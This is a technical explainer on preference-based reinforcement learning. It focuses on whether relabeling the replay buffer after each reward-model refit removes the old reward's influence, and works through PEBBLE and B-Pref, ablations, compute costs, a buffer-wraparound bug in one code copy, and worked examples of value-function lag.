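# Relabeling the replay buffer when a learned reward model is updated in preference-based reinforcement learning

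## Learned rewards, stored experience and the places an old reward can persist

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a way to train an agent when nobody can write down a good reward function. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward after each action and adjusts its policy (the rule that picks its actions) to collect as much reward as possible over time. In the preference-based version, a teacher picks the better clip from each pair of short clips of the agent's behaviour. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict rewards that agree with those choices, and the agent trains on the predictions. The teacher keeps comparing clips as the agent improves, so the reward model keeps changing.

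Updating the reward model causes a problem for agents that learn from stored experience, because the reward stored with each step then comes from a model no longer in use. The usual remedy is relabeling, which overwrites every stored reward with the current model's prediction. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) does this at every update, as do many later methods. A recent example is *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic, 2026), which relabels the whole store of an agent that controls traffic lights, with a language model as the teacher. It remains an open question how much of the old reward's influence relabeling removes.

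### From comparisons to a reward

A simulated two-legged walker can be trained to walk to the right with a hand-written reward, but that reward may not produce the intended gait. Lee and colleagues observed a walker earn the maximum score while using only one leg. A person comparing clips can prefer the gait that uses both legs.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled this kind of teaching up to deep networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their instructions to paid raters show how little the teacher has to supply. For the walker, raters chose the clip in which the joint where the three limbs meet moved further right. If the clips were about equal on that, they chose the one in which the joint was higher. Raters could also call a tie or say they could not tell, and only the pairs they could not judge were discarded. They took three to five seconds per answer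 on average.

Each clip is a segment, a short run of states (the walker's posture and speed) and actions (the forces at its joints). The reward model, written r̂, outputs a number r̂(s, a) for every state and action. Adding these up over a segment A gives a predicted total, R̂(A). The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired contests, then turns two totals into the probability that the teacher prefers A to B:

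P(A ≻ B) = exp R̂(A) / [exp R̂(A) + exp R̂(B)]

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two segments' total rewards, much as a chess player's expected chance of winning depends on the gap between the two players' Elo ratings. The walker segments in PEBBLE are 50 steps long. If the model predicts a reward of 0.30 per step for A and 0.26 for B, the totals are 15 and 13, and the formula gives A an 88% chance of being preferred.

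Fitting the model is then a classification problem. Write y(A) = 1 and y(B) = 0 if the teacher chose A, the reverse if the teacher chose B, and one half each for a tie. The cross-entropy loss, averaged over all recorded comparisons, is

L = −[y(A) log P(A ≻ B) + y(B) log P(B ≻ A)]

The loss on this pair is about 0.13 if the teacher chose A and about 2.13 if the teacher chose B. In the second case, training raises the predicted rewards for B's steps and lowers those for A's. No one scored the individual steps, so the model has to learn from many comparisons which moments made a clip the better one.

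The comparisons also leave the absolute level of the reward undetermined. If 0.1 is added to every prediction, the probabilities for clips of equal length don't change, and neither does the loss. Two successive reward models can therefore rank gaits identically but assign them different rewards. To limit these differences, Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predictions to zero mean and a constant spread, and PEBBLE passes them through a tanh function that keeps each one between −1 and 1.

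A feedback session is one round of new comparisons followed by a refit of the reward model. With a budget of 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE's walker experiment collects 140 every 20,000 steps, or roughly every 20 episodes, which makes ten sessions. The teacher in such experiments is often a program. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for these methods, simulates teachers that compare clips by a hidden true reward, including one that gives the wrong answer a tenth of the time. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses a vision-language model as the teacher for a simulated robot arm. All of these experiments alternate between refitting the reward model and training the policy.

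### The replay buffer and the critic's target

The walker's experience goes into a replay buffer. In the basic form, described in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), the agent stores a transition at each step, consisting of the state, action, reward and next state. It later trains on random draws from the buffer, so one step of experience can serve many updates. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual implementation as a circular buffer in which each new transition replaces the oldest. In the common Atari setting, the buffer holds a million transitions, and the oldest come from a policy 250,000 gradient updates in the past.

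An off-policy algorithm can learn from stored experience, while an on-policy algorithm needs fresh data from the current policy. Christiano and colleagues stayed on-policy, partly because the learned reward kept changing. A stored reward remains correct when the environment supplies a fixed reward, but a learned reward is the model's prediction at the time and can become outdated when the model is updated.

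PEBBLE trains the walker with soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm that Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) set out in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*. It has two main parts. The critic, written Q, estimates the discounted future reward after taking an action in a state. The actor is the policy itself. To train the critic, the algorithm draws a transition (s, a, r, s′) from the buffer and computes a Bellman target:

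y = r + γ V̄(s′)

Here γ is a discount factor, 0.99 in PEBBLE, and V̄(s′) is an estimate of everything that comes after the next state:

V̄(s′) = average over the policy's actions a′ of [Q̄(s′, a′) − α log π(a′ | s′)]

The logarithm is a bonus for acting randomly, which encourages exploration, and the temperature α sets its weight. Q̄ is the target network, a delayed copy of the critic. PEBBLE updates this copy as a moving average, shifting its weights 0.5% of the way towards the critic's at each update. Other algorithms keep the copy frozen and replace it from time to time. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview, describes both options. Training reduces the squared difference between Q(s, a) and y.

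The actor's loss is the average of α log π(a | s) − Q(s, a) over states drawn from the same buffer. Minimizing it shifts the actor towards actions to which the critic, Q, assigns high values, while keeping it somewhat random. The loss contains no reward term, so the teacher's preferences reach the actor only through Q.

Refitting the reward model and relabeling the buffer immediately changes the first term of every target by r̂_new(s, a) − r̂_old(s, a). The second term does not change at that moment, because it comes from networks trained on the old model's rewards.

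The two terms also differ greatly in size. With predictions between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, one reward contributes at most 1 to a target, while a discounted sum of rewards can reach 100 (ignoring the randomness bonus). Suppose the old model gave a steady one-legged hop a reward of 0.5 per step, so that its value had settled at 50, and new comparisons lower that reward to 0.2. The correct value under the new model is 20, but the first target after relabeling is 0.2 + 0.99 × 50 = 49.7. The reward model's offset is arbitrary, yet a refit that adds 0.1 to every prediction raises every correct value by 10, even if it adds no new information about walking.

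Leaving the labels alone would be worse in one respect, because new transitions would enter the buffer with a reward of 0.2 per hop while old ones kept 0.5. The critic would have to fit both and would settle somewhere between them, depending on how many of each the buffer contained.

The second term of the target also changes, even when the reward model is not refit. Training an estimate towards a target that includes another estimate is called bootstrapping, and *Faster Deep Reinforcement Learning with Slower Online Network* (2021) attributes its difficulty to the target's dependence on the parameters of the network being trained, which does not occur in supervised learning. *Adam on Local Time* (2024) notes that the target can shift gradually, or abruptly when an algorithm swaps in a new target network. *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020)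 lists at least three things that change during training even in a fixed environment: the states the policy visits, the true value of that policy, and the bootstrapped targets. A learned reward adds another source of change, and although the target network damps changes in the second term, nothing in the algorithm damps changes in the reward.

Haarnoja and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, repeating the Bellman update brings the critic to the correct values from any starting point, including an old critic's values. But the proof assumes exact updates, a finite set of actions and unlimited repetitions, whereas the walker has a neural network, continuous joint forces and 20,000 steps until the next refit.

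### Where an earlier reward can survive a refit

An earlier reward model can leave traces in the stored reward labels, the critic and its target network, the policy, the mix of states in the buffer, and the new reward model. Relabeling directly changes only the stored reward labels.

Stale labels in the replay buffer are the simplest way an old reward can persist. PEBBLE's walker explores for its first 10,000 steps, when its only reward is a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Without relabeling, a buffer large enough to keep the whole run would end up holding those bonuses alongside the outputs of ten successive reward models. Relabeling removes this mixture completely, because every label then comes from the same reward function.

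The critic and the target network hold stale values, like the 50 for the one-legged hop. Relabeling affects them only indirectly, by changing the targets for later updates, and the speed of that correction is in dispute. The optimizer, the routine that turns gradients into weight changes, may also retain a little of the old reward's influence. It keeps two running averages of past gradients, and *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL* (2023) proposes clearing them each time the target network changes because averages from one target contaminate the learning of the next. With PEBBLE's settings, the longer average spans roughly a thousand updates, so this influence should be brief.

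The policy still reflects the old reward after the reward model is updated. A walker that has learned to hop will keep hopping until the critic ranks another gait higher, so until then most of the new experience it collects is hopping. Discarding the replay buffer does not fix this. Christiano and colleagues had no replay buffer for their agents, yet for the simulated robots they still had to adjust the bonus for random behaviour, because a policy that has settled under one reward may explore too little when the reward changes. The policy also affects the critic's target, since V̄(s′) averages over the actions the policy would take.

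An old reward can also persist in the buffer's mix of states, because it shaped the behaviour that was stored and relabeling changes only the rewards. If early comparisons mainly taught the walker to stay upright, the buffer fills with standing and swaying. Relabeling gives all of it correct rewards under the new model but adds no strides. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, showed how far stored and current behaviour can drift apart. They ran PEBBLE on a small navigation task and plotted the segments that standard selection schemes picked from the buffer for the teacher to compare. These segments typically lay outside the region the current policy visited. Old states are not necessarily bad to learn from.

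The reward model itself is the least obvious place for an old reward to persist, because it has just been updated. PEBBLE keeps training the same network on comparisons drawn from all sessions so far. By the tenth session, nine tenths of the walker's comparisons come from earlier sessions. If the teacher is consistent, these comparisons still reflect the teacher's preferences, so they are not stale in the way a stored reward is. But they may concern behaviour that no longer matters, such as which of two falls was less clumsy. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start of training, the model captured only part of the true reward. In the game Pong, for example, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so they played endless volleys. In their main Atari runs, which used up to 5,500 human comparisons, they kept only the latest 3,000 so that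 new ones would have enough influence. Relabeling copies any bias that old comparisons leave in r̂ into every transition in the buffer.

Researchers disagree about which of these traces matter in practice. Some think relabeling the whole buffer is enough, because ordinary off-policy learning can correct the rest once the labels agree. Others think the value function lags behind the new labels, so the agent keeps pursuing the old reward for some time after the relabeling. A more drastic view is that the networks need to be reset and then retrained on the relabeled experience. Others argue that old labels are a lesser problem than old experience and overestimated values, which cause problems for off-policy agents even when the reward never changes. Some would store no reward labels at all, and would either compute each reward from the current model when the agent draws a transition or learn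 on-policy from fresh experience.

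## The case for relabeling the whole buffer

The argument for relabeling starts with the limited number of comparisons a person can answer. The reward model learns little from an answer if both clips show a simulated walker flailing on the floor. An agent that learns fast from the current reward model soon produces behaviour worth comparing, so the same number of answers provides more information. Christiano and colleagues avoided stale labels by learning on-policy, but their agents used each piece of experience only briefly before discarding it. PEBBLE uses off-policy learning for speed, even though the stored rewards go out of date when the reward model is updated.

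Lee and colleagues write in the B-Pref paper that soft actor-critic needs less experience than PPO, an on-policy algorithm, because it reuses old transitions. That reuse also makes it perform poorly when the reward changes, a case PPO handles better.

Relabeling is meant to keep the first advantage without the weakness. A stale reward is easy to replace because the buffer already contains the state and the action, the only inputs the reward model needs. The model can therefore score an old transition exactly as it scores a new one, with no further teacher feedback or simulation.

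### PEBBLE's procedure

PEBBLE has one preparatory phase and then a loop. For the walker, with the settings from the previous section, it goes as follows.

1. The walker explores without a teacher for 10,000 steps. Its reward in each state is the logarithm of the distance to the k-th nearest state among those it has visited, so it earns more in postures unlike the ones it has already tried. The agent trains on this bonus and stores it with each transition.
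2. A feedback session begins. The algorithm picks pairs of segments from the stored experience, 140 in each session, and the teacher says which segment in each pair is better. The answers join all the earlier ones.
3. The reward model trains on random batches from the full set of answers.
4. The new reward model scores every transition in the replay buffer, and its predictions overwrite the stored rewards.
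5. The agent goes back to ordinary soft actor-critic. It acts, stores each new transition with the current model's reward, draws random batches from the buffer and updates the critic and the actor. After 20,000 steps the next feedback session begins.

When the teacher's budget runs out, only the last step continues.

The exploration phase exists to help the teacher. B-Pref explains that a random policy visits few kinds of state and does nothing coherent, so without this phase the first comparisons would all look alike. The first relabeling overwrites the bonuses that the phase leaves in the buffer.

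The refitted model also labels new transitions and stays fixed until the next session. Between sessions, the agent therefore trains on a standard reinforcement learning problem with a fixed reward. The whole run becomes a sequence of ten such problems in the same simulator, each starting with the networks and experience from the previous one.

Taken individually, a relabeled transition is also as good as a new one. The next state depends on the walker's physics, not on the reward. If the walker applied the same forces from the same posture today, it would reach the same next state, and the updated reward model would assign the same reward as relabeling did.

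Someone who writes an agent from the B-Pref paper could easily miss step 4. The paper's text says that PEBBLE relabels all past experience at every update of the reward model, but the pseudocode, which covers both PEBBLE and the on-policy method, has no line for relabeling. It goes directly from training the reward model to collecting more experience. An off-policy agent built from the pseudocode alone would keep every old label.

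### What a critic learns from mixed labels

Suppose the buffer contains 200 transitions in which the walker makes a one-legged hop, with nearly the same posture and movement each time. An early reward model gave the hop +0.8, and 150 of the transitions have this label because the walker hopped a lot at that time. The teacher has since preferred clips with both legs moving, and the current model gives the hop −0.6. The remaining 50 transitions have the new label.

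The critic can't tell the two groups apart, since it sees only the posture and the forces. It trains to reduce the squared difference from its targets, and the number with the smallest average squared difference from a set of targets is their mean. The reward part of that mean is

(150 × 0.8 + 50 × (−0.6)) / 200 = 0.45

With relabeling, all 200 transitions have the label −0.6, so the mean is also −0.6. Without it, the critic learns that the hop earns a fairly good, positive reward, although the current reward model scores it as bad.

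More training on the same buffer won't help, because +0.45 is the correct estimate given the labels in it. This is the main reason to treat stale labels as a more serious fault than stale values. Values learned from the old reward can fade, however slowly, as the critic trains on consistent labels, but mixed labels pull the critic towards the wrong number for as long as they stay mixed. Over an endless run of hops, the error grows a hundredfold, to a value of 45 where the current model implies −60.

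Without relabeling, an agent has to repeat an unwanted behaviour many times to unlearn it, because new experience dilutes the old labels slowly. With 150 old labels of +0.8 in the buffer, the agent needs 200 labels of −0.6 before the mean drops to zero, so it has to make another 150 hops. To bring the mean down to −0.5, it needs 1,950 labels of −0.6.

An outdated reward that is too low is probably worse than one that is too high. Suppose the early model gave a long stride −0.6 and the current one gives it +0.8. The critic still rates long strides poorly, so the actor avoids them and the buffer gains few new strides with the higher reward. The error may last until the actor tries a long stride again by chance. When the outdated reward is too high, the actor keeps taking the action, which adds new experience with the corrected reward.

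The same dilution can be calculated for a whole run. If the first feedback session comes right after the 10,000 exploration steps and the others follow every 20,000 steps, the tenth and last is at step 190,000. Without relabeling, none of the buffer's labels would come from the final reward model at that point, and about a tenth would at step 210,000. At step 500,000, 38% of the buffer would still be labeled with exploration bonuses or rewards from the nine earlier models, assuming the buffer is large enough to keep everything.

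The harm from keeping old labels depends on how much successive reward models differ. If the tenth model differs from the ninth by a few hundredths on most transitions, their labels are almost interchangeable. The first few models are more likely to be badly wrong because they were trained on only a few hundred comparisons, and the exploration bonuses aren't estimates of the task reward.

### The experiments of 2021

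The PEBBLE paper tested the full method on three simulated robots: a walker, a running cheetah and a four-legged robot. A scripted teacher compared segments using the task's true reward, which was not available to the agent, and each result came from ten runs. The baseline was Preference PPO, a version of Christiano and colleagues' on-policy method. PEBBLE received up to 1,400 comparisons and Preference PPO up to 2,100.

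With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. Preference PPO, even with more comparisons, did worse than PPO trained on the true reward. Comparing each method with its own algorithm trained on the true reward is sensible because soft actor-critic tends to beat PPO on these robots for reasons unrelated to preferences.

The comparison still gives little evidence about relabeling in particular, because the two methods also differ in their learning algorithm and in whether they keep old experience. It does show that an off-policy agent with relabeling can get by on fewer preference comparisons than an on-policy agent, which has no stored rewards to become outdated.

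B-Pref repeated the comparison with more kinds of teacher. Lee and colleagues gave both methods the same exploration phase and the same way of choosing segment pairs, which rules out two possible explanations for PEBBLE's lead. They divided each agent's true return by that of an agent trained on the true reward, then averaged the middle half of ten runs so that a few extreme runs could not decide the result. PEBBLE did better in most of the environments, with the largest gains on two tasks in which a robot arm presses a button or sweeps an object into a hole. Both methods often did poorly when the teacher gave wrong answers, since relabeling does not protect against such errors.

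They also varied when the comparisons arrived. One schedule used the same number of questions each time, another started with twice as many and used fewer later, and a third started with half as many. The front-loaded schedule made no big difference in most environments, although one might expect it to help an off-policy agent by completing more of the reward model's learning before the buffer grew large. This supports the view that an agent with relabeling copes well with late changes to its reward, but only weakly, because the schedule also affects the quality of the comparisons.

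The direct test of relabeling is an ablation (an experiment that tests a method with parts removed to see what each contributes) in the PEBBLE paper. It used 1,400 comparisons on Quadruped-walk, a task in which a four-legged robot has to walk. The baseline agent had neither relabeling nor an exploration phase, and the two were added in that order. Relabeling improved performance significantly, which the paper attributes to the agent becoming robust to changes in its reward model. Adding the exploration phase then made learning faster and improved the final result.

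This ablation is good evidence that relabeling can matter a great deal, and it is the paper's only evidence that isolates the effect. It covers one robot, one task and one budget. Quadruped has more joints to coordinate than the walker, and wrong labels may do more damage on a harder task. The paper has no matching pair of curves for the walker, the cheetah or any of the robot-arm tasks, so it doesn't show how large the effect usually is. The ablation also compares relabeling only with leaving the old labels in place, not with emptying the buffer, shrinking it or handling old labels in some other way.

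### A second ablation, with labels frozen at zero

A later experiment removed relabeling from part of a buffer. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to pretrain the reward model without teacher feedback. They collected 50,000 transitions from a robot acting at random and labeled them all with zero, the task's lowest possible reward. They trained the reward model on these labels first so that it would initially give random behaviour low rewards. They then added the same transitions to the agent's replay buffer and began the usual loop of feedback and relabeling.

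In an appendix experiment on Walker-walk, Muslimani and Taylor stopped relabeling these 50,000 transitions, so their rewards stayed at zero for the whole run. The agent did worse than the one that relabeled everything. They think this is likely because the error in the made-up labels persists without relabeling, whereas relabeling lets it shrink as the reward model improves.

The result agrees with PEBBLE's ablation, on a second robot, but it tests something different. The frozen labels were zeros assigned in advance, which contain no information from a teacher, whereas a label from an earlier reward model is an outdated estimate of what the teacher likes. The rest of the buffer kept receiving new labels, so the experiment shows the effect of one frozen block in an otherwise current buffer. The teacher also gave each segment a numerical score instead of comparing pairs, so this isn't strictly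 preference-based reinforcement learning, although the agent's side of the procedure is the same.

The frozen block of 50,000 random transitions made up much of the buffer early in training, when it mattered most. Its share was about 70% once the agent had taken 20,000 steps of its own, and about 9% by the end of a 500,000-step run.

It is a little surprising that the zeros did any harm. The same appendix shows that a random walker's true reward is close to zero, so most of the frozen labels can't have been far off. One possible explanation is that the reward model's predictions in this setup can go below zero, while the task's true reward can't. A stumble labeled zero then looks better than one the model scores at −0.2. This could be worse with pairwise comparisons, because they don't determine the absolute level of the reward, and a fixed label of zero might fall anywhere in the model's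 range.

Another result from Muslimani and Taylor shows how much relabeling depends on the reward model. When they replaced the random transitions with transitions from a fully trained cheetah and labeled those zero as well, the method failed. PEBBLE relabels throughout training, but the reward model had itself trained on the wrong zeros, so it presumably couldn't correct them.

The other result comes from their main experiments on Walker-walk with just 100 comparisons. Over five runs each, plain PEBBLE ended with an average return of 174 and PEBBLE with the head start reached 490. Both agents relabeled their buffers after every refit, so the difference came from something else, probably in good part the reward model. Up-to-date labels help only if the current model is better than the ones it replaced. It usually is, because it was trained on more comparisons, but the procedure doesn't check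 this.

### The schedule and what it costs

The figures below show how often relabeling happens and how much computing it takes. They are calculated from the published settings, not measured.

On the walker and the cheetah, ten feedback sessions mean ten relabelings. With the first at step 10,000 and the last at step 190,000, the buffer contains 10,000 transitions at the first relabeling, 30,000 at the second and 190,000 at the tenth. Altogether the reward model rescores

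10,000 + 30,000 + 50,000 + … + 190,000 = 1,000,000

transitions. Over the first 200,000 steps, the critic meanwhile trains on batches of 1,024 transitions. If the agent makes one gradient update per environment step, which is the setting that Muslimani and Taylor list for their soft actor-critic agents, it draws 200,000 × 1,024, or about 205 million. So the reward model scores one stored transition for every 205 that the critic trains on.

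Rescoring a transition also takes less computation than training on it each time it is drawn, so relabeling adds almost no computation for these robots. B-Pref's reward model consists of three networks with three layers of 256 units, so its hidden layers need about 0.4 million multiplications per transition. One pass through the walker's critic, which has two layers of 1,024 units, needs about a million, and training also involves running the target network and the actor and computing gradients.

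A general formula shows when this would change. Suppose there are n feedback sessions at equal intervals of d steps, the buffer keeps everything, and each step brings one critic update on a batch of B transitions. Relabeling then rescores about d × n² / 2 transitions, and the critic draws n × d × B. The ratio of the first to the second is

n / (2B)

The interval cancels out of the ratio, which for the walker is 10 / 2,048, or about half a percent. The two counts would be equal only after about 2,000 feedback sessions.

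B-Pref's robot-arm tasks come closer to that. Their largest budget is 20,000 comparisons, collected in sessions of 100 every 5,000 steps, so the reward model is refit 200 times.

| Setting | Relabelings | Interval (steps) | Transitions rescored | Transitions drawn for the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE, walker and cheetah, 1,400 comparisons | 10 | 20,000 | 1.0 million | 205 million |
| PEBBLE, Quadruped, 1,400 comparisons | 10 | 30,000 | 1.5 million | 307 million |
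| B-Pref, robot arm, 20,000 comparisons | 200 | 5,000 | about 100 million | about 510 million |

All three rows assume one update per step and a first session at step 10,000. In the last row, the reward model scores one transition for every five the critic draws. This scoring is no longer negligible, but training the networks still takes most of the compute.

Few human teachers would cause so many refits. In Muslimani and Taylor's study with human teachers, each participant spent between an hour and an hour and a half and gave 40 or 48 answers, enough for four feedback sessions on one task and six on the other. When the teacher is a program or a language model, there can be many more sessions and much more computation, especially if the reward model is a large network that takes images as input.

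The schedule also means that the reward model stops changing after the tenth session, when the budget runs out, so no label goes stale again. On the walker this happens before step 200,000. In a run of 500,000 steps, the agent therefore spends more than 60% of its training with a fixed reward and a fully consistent buffer, the situation soft actor-critic was designed for. Muslimani and Taylor's walker experiments with 100 comparisons, 20 per session, have only five refits, so the reward stops changing even earlier.

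This helps explain how such a simple remedy can produce such good final scores. The critic has hundreds of thousands of updates to lose whatever it still retains of the earlier rewards. In the robot-arm tasks with 200 refits, by contrast, the reward keeps changing for about a million steps, and the agent never gets a long final stretch with a fixed reward.

Rescoring old transitions is easier than collecting new ones, which is also why nobody empties the buffer at each refit. Emptying it would remove the stale labels just as thoroughly, but at the walker's tenth session it would discard 190,000 transitions, and the agent would have to collect new ones in the simulator or, worse, on a real robot. Rescoring those 190,000 transitions takes 950 passes through the reward model at 200 transitions per pass.

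### When a full buffer wraps around

An agent can follow the relabeling procedure and still leave some labels unchanged because of an implementation detail. In a circular replay buffer, a write pointer marks the slot for the next transition and returns to slot zero after reaching the end.

In one public copy of the PEBBLE family of code, extended so that it can store a camera image with each transition, the relabeling loop runs from slot zero up to the write pointer. While the buffer is filling, that range includes every slot in use. Once the buffer has wrapped, the range contains only the newest transitions, and the loop skips the oldest ones, which are above the pointer. The function that draws training batches, in the same file, samples from all the slots when the buffer is full, so the agent keeps learning from labels that the loop did not update.

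Suppose a buffer holds 100,000 transitions, feedback sessions occur every 20,000 steps, and the relabeling loop runs from index zero to the write pointer. The session at step 80,000 relabels every transition in the buffer. At step 100,000 the buffer is full and the pointer has just returned to zero, so the loop relabels nothing. At step 120,000 the pointer is at 20,000, so the loop relabels the newest 20,000 transitions and skips the other 80,000, which still have rewards from the model of step 80,000, two refits ago. On average, four fifths of each training batch will then have outdated labels, even though the agent appears to relabel its whole buffer. By step 180,000 the loop skips only 20,000 transitions, but their labels are five refits old.

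The fault is in this copy's loop, not in PEBBLE's algorithm, which relabels every transition. A small fix is to run the loop to the end of the buffer when the buffer is full, as the sampling function already does.

In many experiments the limit does no harm. If the buffer has room for the entire run, it never wraps. If the teacher's budget runs out before the buffer fills, the last relabeling still reaches every stored transition, and later wrapping only replaces old transitions with new ones labeled by the same reward model. A walker run whose last feedback session comes at step 190,000 is unaffected if the buffer holds more than 190,000 transitions. B-Pref's longest robot-arm schedule needs room for about a million.

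The danger is greater with images. By default, this copy stores 300 by 300 pixel images with three colour channels, each taking up 270,000 bytes. A million of them would need 270 gigabytes of memory, and 100,000 would need 27. Anyone who trains a reward model on images therefore has a strong reason to choose a small buffer, which is more likely to wrap while the reward is still changing. Agents that receive feedback indefinitely would also run into the problem, whatever their buffer size.

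### How later methods took it up

Relabeling spread along with PEBBLE's code. Lee and colleagues released the B-Pref software with launch scripts arranged by task, type of teacher and budget, so anyone with a new idea about reward learning could start from a working agent. Muslimani and Taylor describe relabeling all transitions at every update as a core feature of PEBBLE and of three methods built on it.

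Each of those three changes something else. RUNE encourages exploration by giving the agent an extra reward where the reward model's networks disagree. That bonus also depends on the reward model, so a stored copy would go out of date too. SURF uses the reward model to label additional pairs of segments when its predictions are confident, and trims segments to get more variety from each comparison. MRN uses the critic's performance on the preference data when updating the reward model.

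The overall design is still in use. *RIME* (2024), a method for learning from teachers who make mistakes, describes pre-training followed by online training as widely adopted. It keeps that sequence but filters out comparisons that look wrong before the reward model learns from them. Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026), who trained a traffic-light controller with a language model as the teacher, still relabel the whole replay buffer.

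Such wide use shows that relabeling takes little compute, is easy to add and works well enough to build on. It is weaker evidence of how much relabeling contributes, because later papers usually relabel in every agent they compare. Muslimani and Taylor, for example, tested their head start with four algorithms on nine tasks. The head start significantly improved performance in 23 of the 36 cases, but in all 36 the agents with and without it relabeled their buffers.

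## The case that the value function lags behind the new labels

Relabeling corrects the reward in every Bellman target at once, but the value estimate in the target still reflects the old rewards. According to the lag argument, the labels do need correcting, but the correction then has to spread through the value function one backup (one application of the Bellman update) at a time.

### A chain of three states

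For example, an agent moves along a chain from s0 to s1 to s2 to a goal, where the episode ends. Only the last step earns a reward, which is 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. The critic has learned the resulting state values, which are 0.81 for s0, 0.9 for s1 and 1 for s2.

New comparisons show that the teacher does not care about the goal. The refitted model gives the last step a reward of 0, relabeling writes that 0 into the buffer, and the correct value of every state becomes 0. The critic then trains in synchronous sweeps, each of which updates the values of all three states at once using the previous sweep's values.

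| | s0 | s1 | s2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After relabeling, before any training | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After one sweep | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0 |
| After two sweeps | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| After three sweeps | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first sweep corrects only s2, the one state whose own reward changed. The target for s1 is still 0 + 0.9 × 1 because it uses the old value of s2. So s0 keeps its full value through two sweeps, even though the data is perfectly labeled. Relabeling changed nothing at s0 and s1, where the reward was 0 under both models. Their values came entirely from the states that follow them, so the further a state is from s2, the longer it keeps its old value.

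The delay can affect behaviour. Suppose s0 also has an exit that gives an immediate reward of 0.5 under both reward models. The chain was worth 0.81 under the old model and is worth 0 under the new one, but the critic's estimate for the chain stays above its estimate for the exit until the third sweep. Until then, a greedy agent keeps walking to the goal, even though the labels in its buffer no longer give any reward for reaching it.

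The delay also depends on the order of the updates. Updating s2, then s1, then s0 would bring all three values up to date in one pass, but a replay buffer supplies transitions in random order. If the agent draws one of the three transitions at a time, it needs nine draws on average to get the one from s2, later the one from s1, and later still the one from s0. Large batches don't remove the delay, because all the targets in a batch are computed from the same old values.

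### How large the gap is and how fast it closes

The same reasoning works for any environment if the policy stays fixed. Write Q for the list of all action values, r for the list of all rewards, and P for the matrix of probabilities that one state and action will lead to another under the policy. The Bellman equation for a fixed policy, which Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use as a starting point, then reads Q = r + γPQ. Solving it for Q gives (I − γP)⁻¹ r, where I is the identity matrix. Doing this for both reward models and subtracting gives

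Q_new − Q_old = (I − γP)⁻¹ (r_new − r_old)

Soft actor-critic's bonus for randomness drops out, because it is the same on both sides when the policy and the temperature are the same. With d for the change in rewards, the right-hand side equals

d + γPd + γ²P²d + γ³P³d + …

The gap at any state and action is therefore the discounted sum of the reward changes the agent will meet from there on. If no reward changes by more than Δ, the first term is at most Δ, the second at most γΔ, and so on, so the gap is at most Δ / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a refit that moves no prediction by more than 0.05 can leave a value wrong by 5. The gap reaches this limit only if all the rewards along the policy's path move in the same direction, because increases and decreases partly cancel.

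The size of Δ depends on how steady the reward model is. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) reports a measurement close to Δ, the variance of each stored transition's predicted reward across refits. Adding a temporal-consistency objective to PEBBLE's reward model made the predictions steadier when there were few comparisons, which is also when it helped the agent most. Steadier predictions may explain only part of the gain, because the rewards may also have been more accurate. The variance also includes shifts that raise or lower every prediction equally, which do less harm than their size suggests.

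The same equation gives the rate at which the gap closes. An exact backup on the relabeled data replaces Q with r_new + γPQ. Subtracting the correct values shows that the new error is γP times the old one. Multiplying by P takes an average, which can't exceed the largest error, so each backup shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its size. At γ = 0.99, it halves in about 69 backups. In the earlier one-legged hop example, the gap of 30 between the old and correct values falls to 15 after 69 exact backups and below 1 after 339.

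Some errors shrink much faster. If averaging over the next step multiplies an error pattern by λ, the pattern is an eigenvector of P with eigenvalue λ, and an exact backup multiplies it by γλ. *Deflated Dynamics Value Iteration* (Lee, Rakhsha and colleagues, 2024) uses this to compute values faster. It removes the patterns with the largest eigenvalues, so that after k backups the error falls as (γ|λ|)^k, where λ is the largest eigenvalue left.

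Suppose a walker is either upright or on the floor, with a 0.5% chance of switching between the two at each step. If the critic's values are too high by some amount for every upright state and too low by the same amount for every state on the floor, the eigenvalue λ of this error is 1 − 2 × 0.005 = 0.99. With a 5% chance of switching, λ is 0.9. If the error is the same in every state, λ is 1, because averaging doesn't change it.

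### The delay a target network adds

PEBBLE computes its critic's targets with a slower target network, so the backups are not exact. Lee and colleagues update that network only after every second gradient step, each time moving it a fraction τ = 0.005 of the way toward the critic. The resulting delay is easy to calculate if we assume the critic always fits its targets exactly.

Suppose the target network's values contain an error e with eigenvalue λ. The critic fits targets built from those values, so its own error is γλe. The target network then moves a fraction τ towards the critic, which leaves

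(1 − τ)e + τγλe = [1 − τ(1 − γλ)]e

If the error is the same everywhere, the factor in brackets is 1 − 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.99995. There are 10,000 such updates in 20,000 gradient steps, and 0.99995 to the power of 10,000 is about 0.61.

| Error pattern | λ | Left after 5,000 gradient steps | Left after 20,000 gradient steps | Half-life in gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same everywhere | 1 | 88% | 61% | 27,700 |
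| Two conditions, switching about every 200 steps | 0.99 | 78% | 37% | 13,900 |
| Two conditions, switching about every 20 steps | 0.9 | 26% | 0.4% | 2,500 |
| Two conditions, equally likely at every step | 0 | almost none | almost none | 280 |

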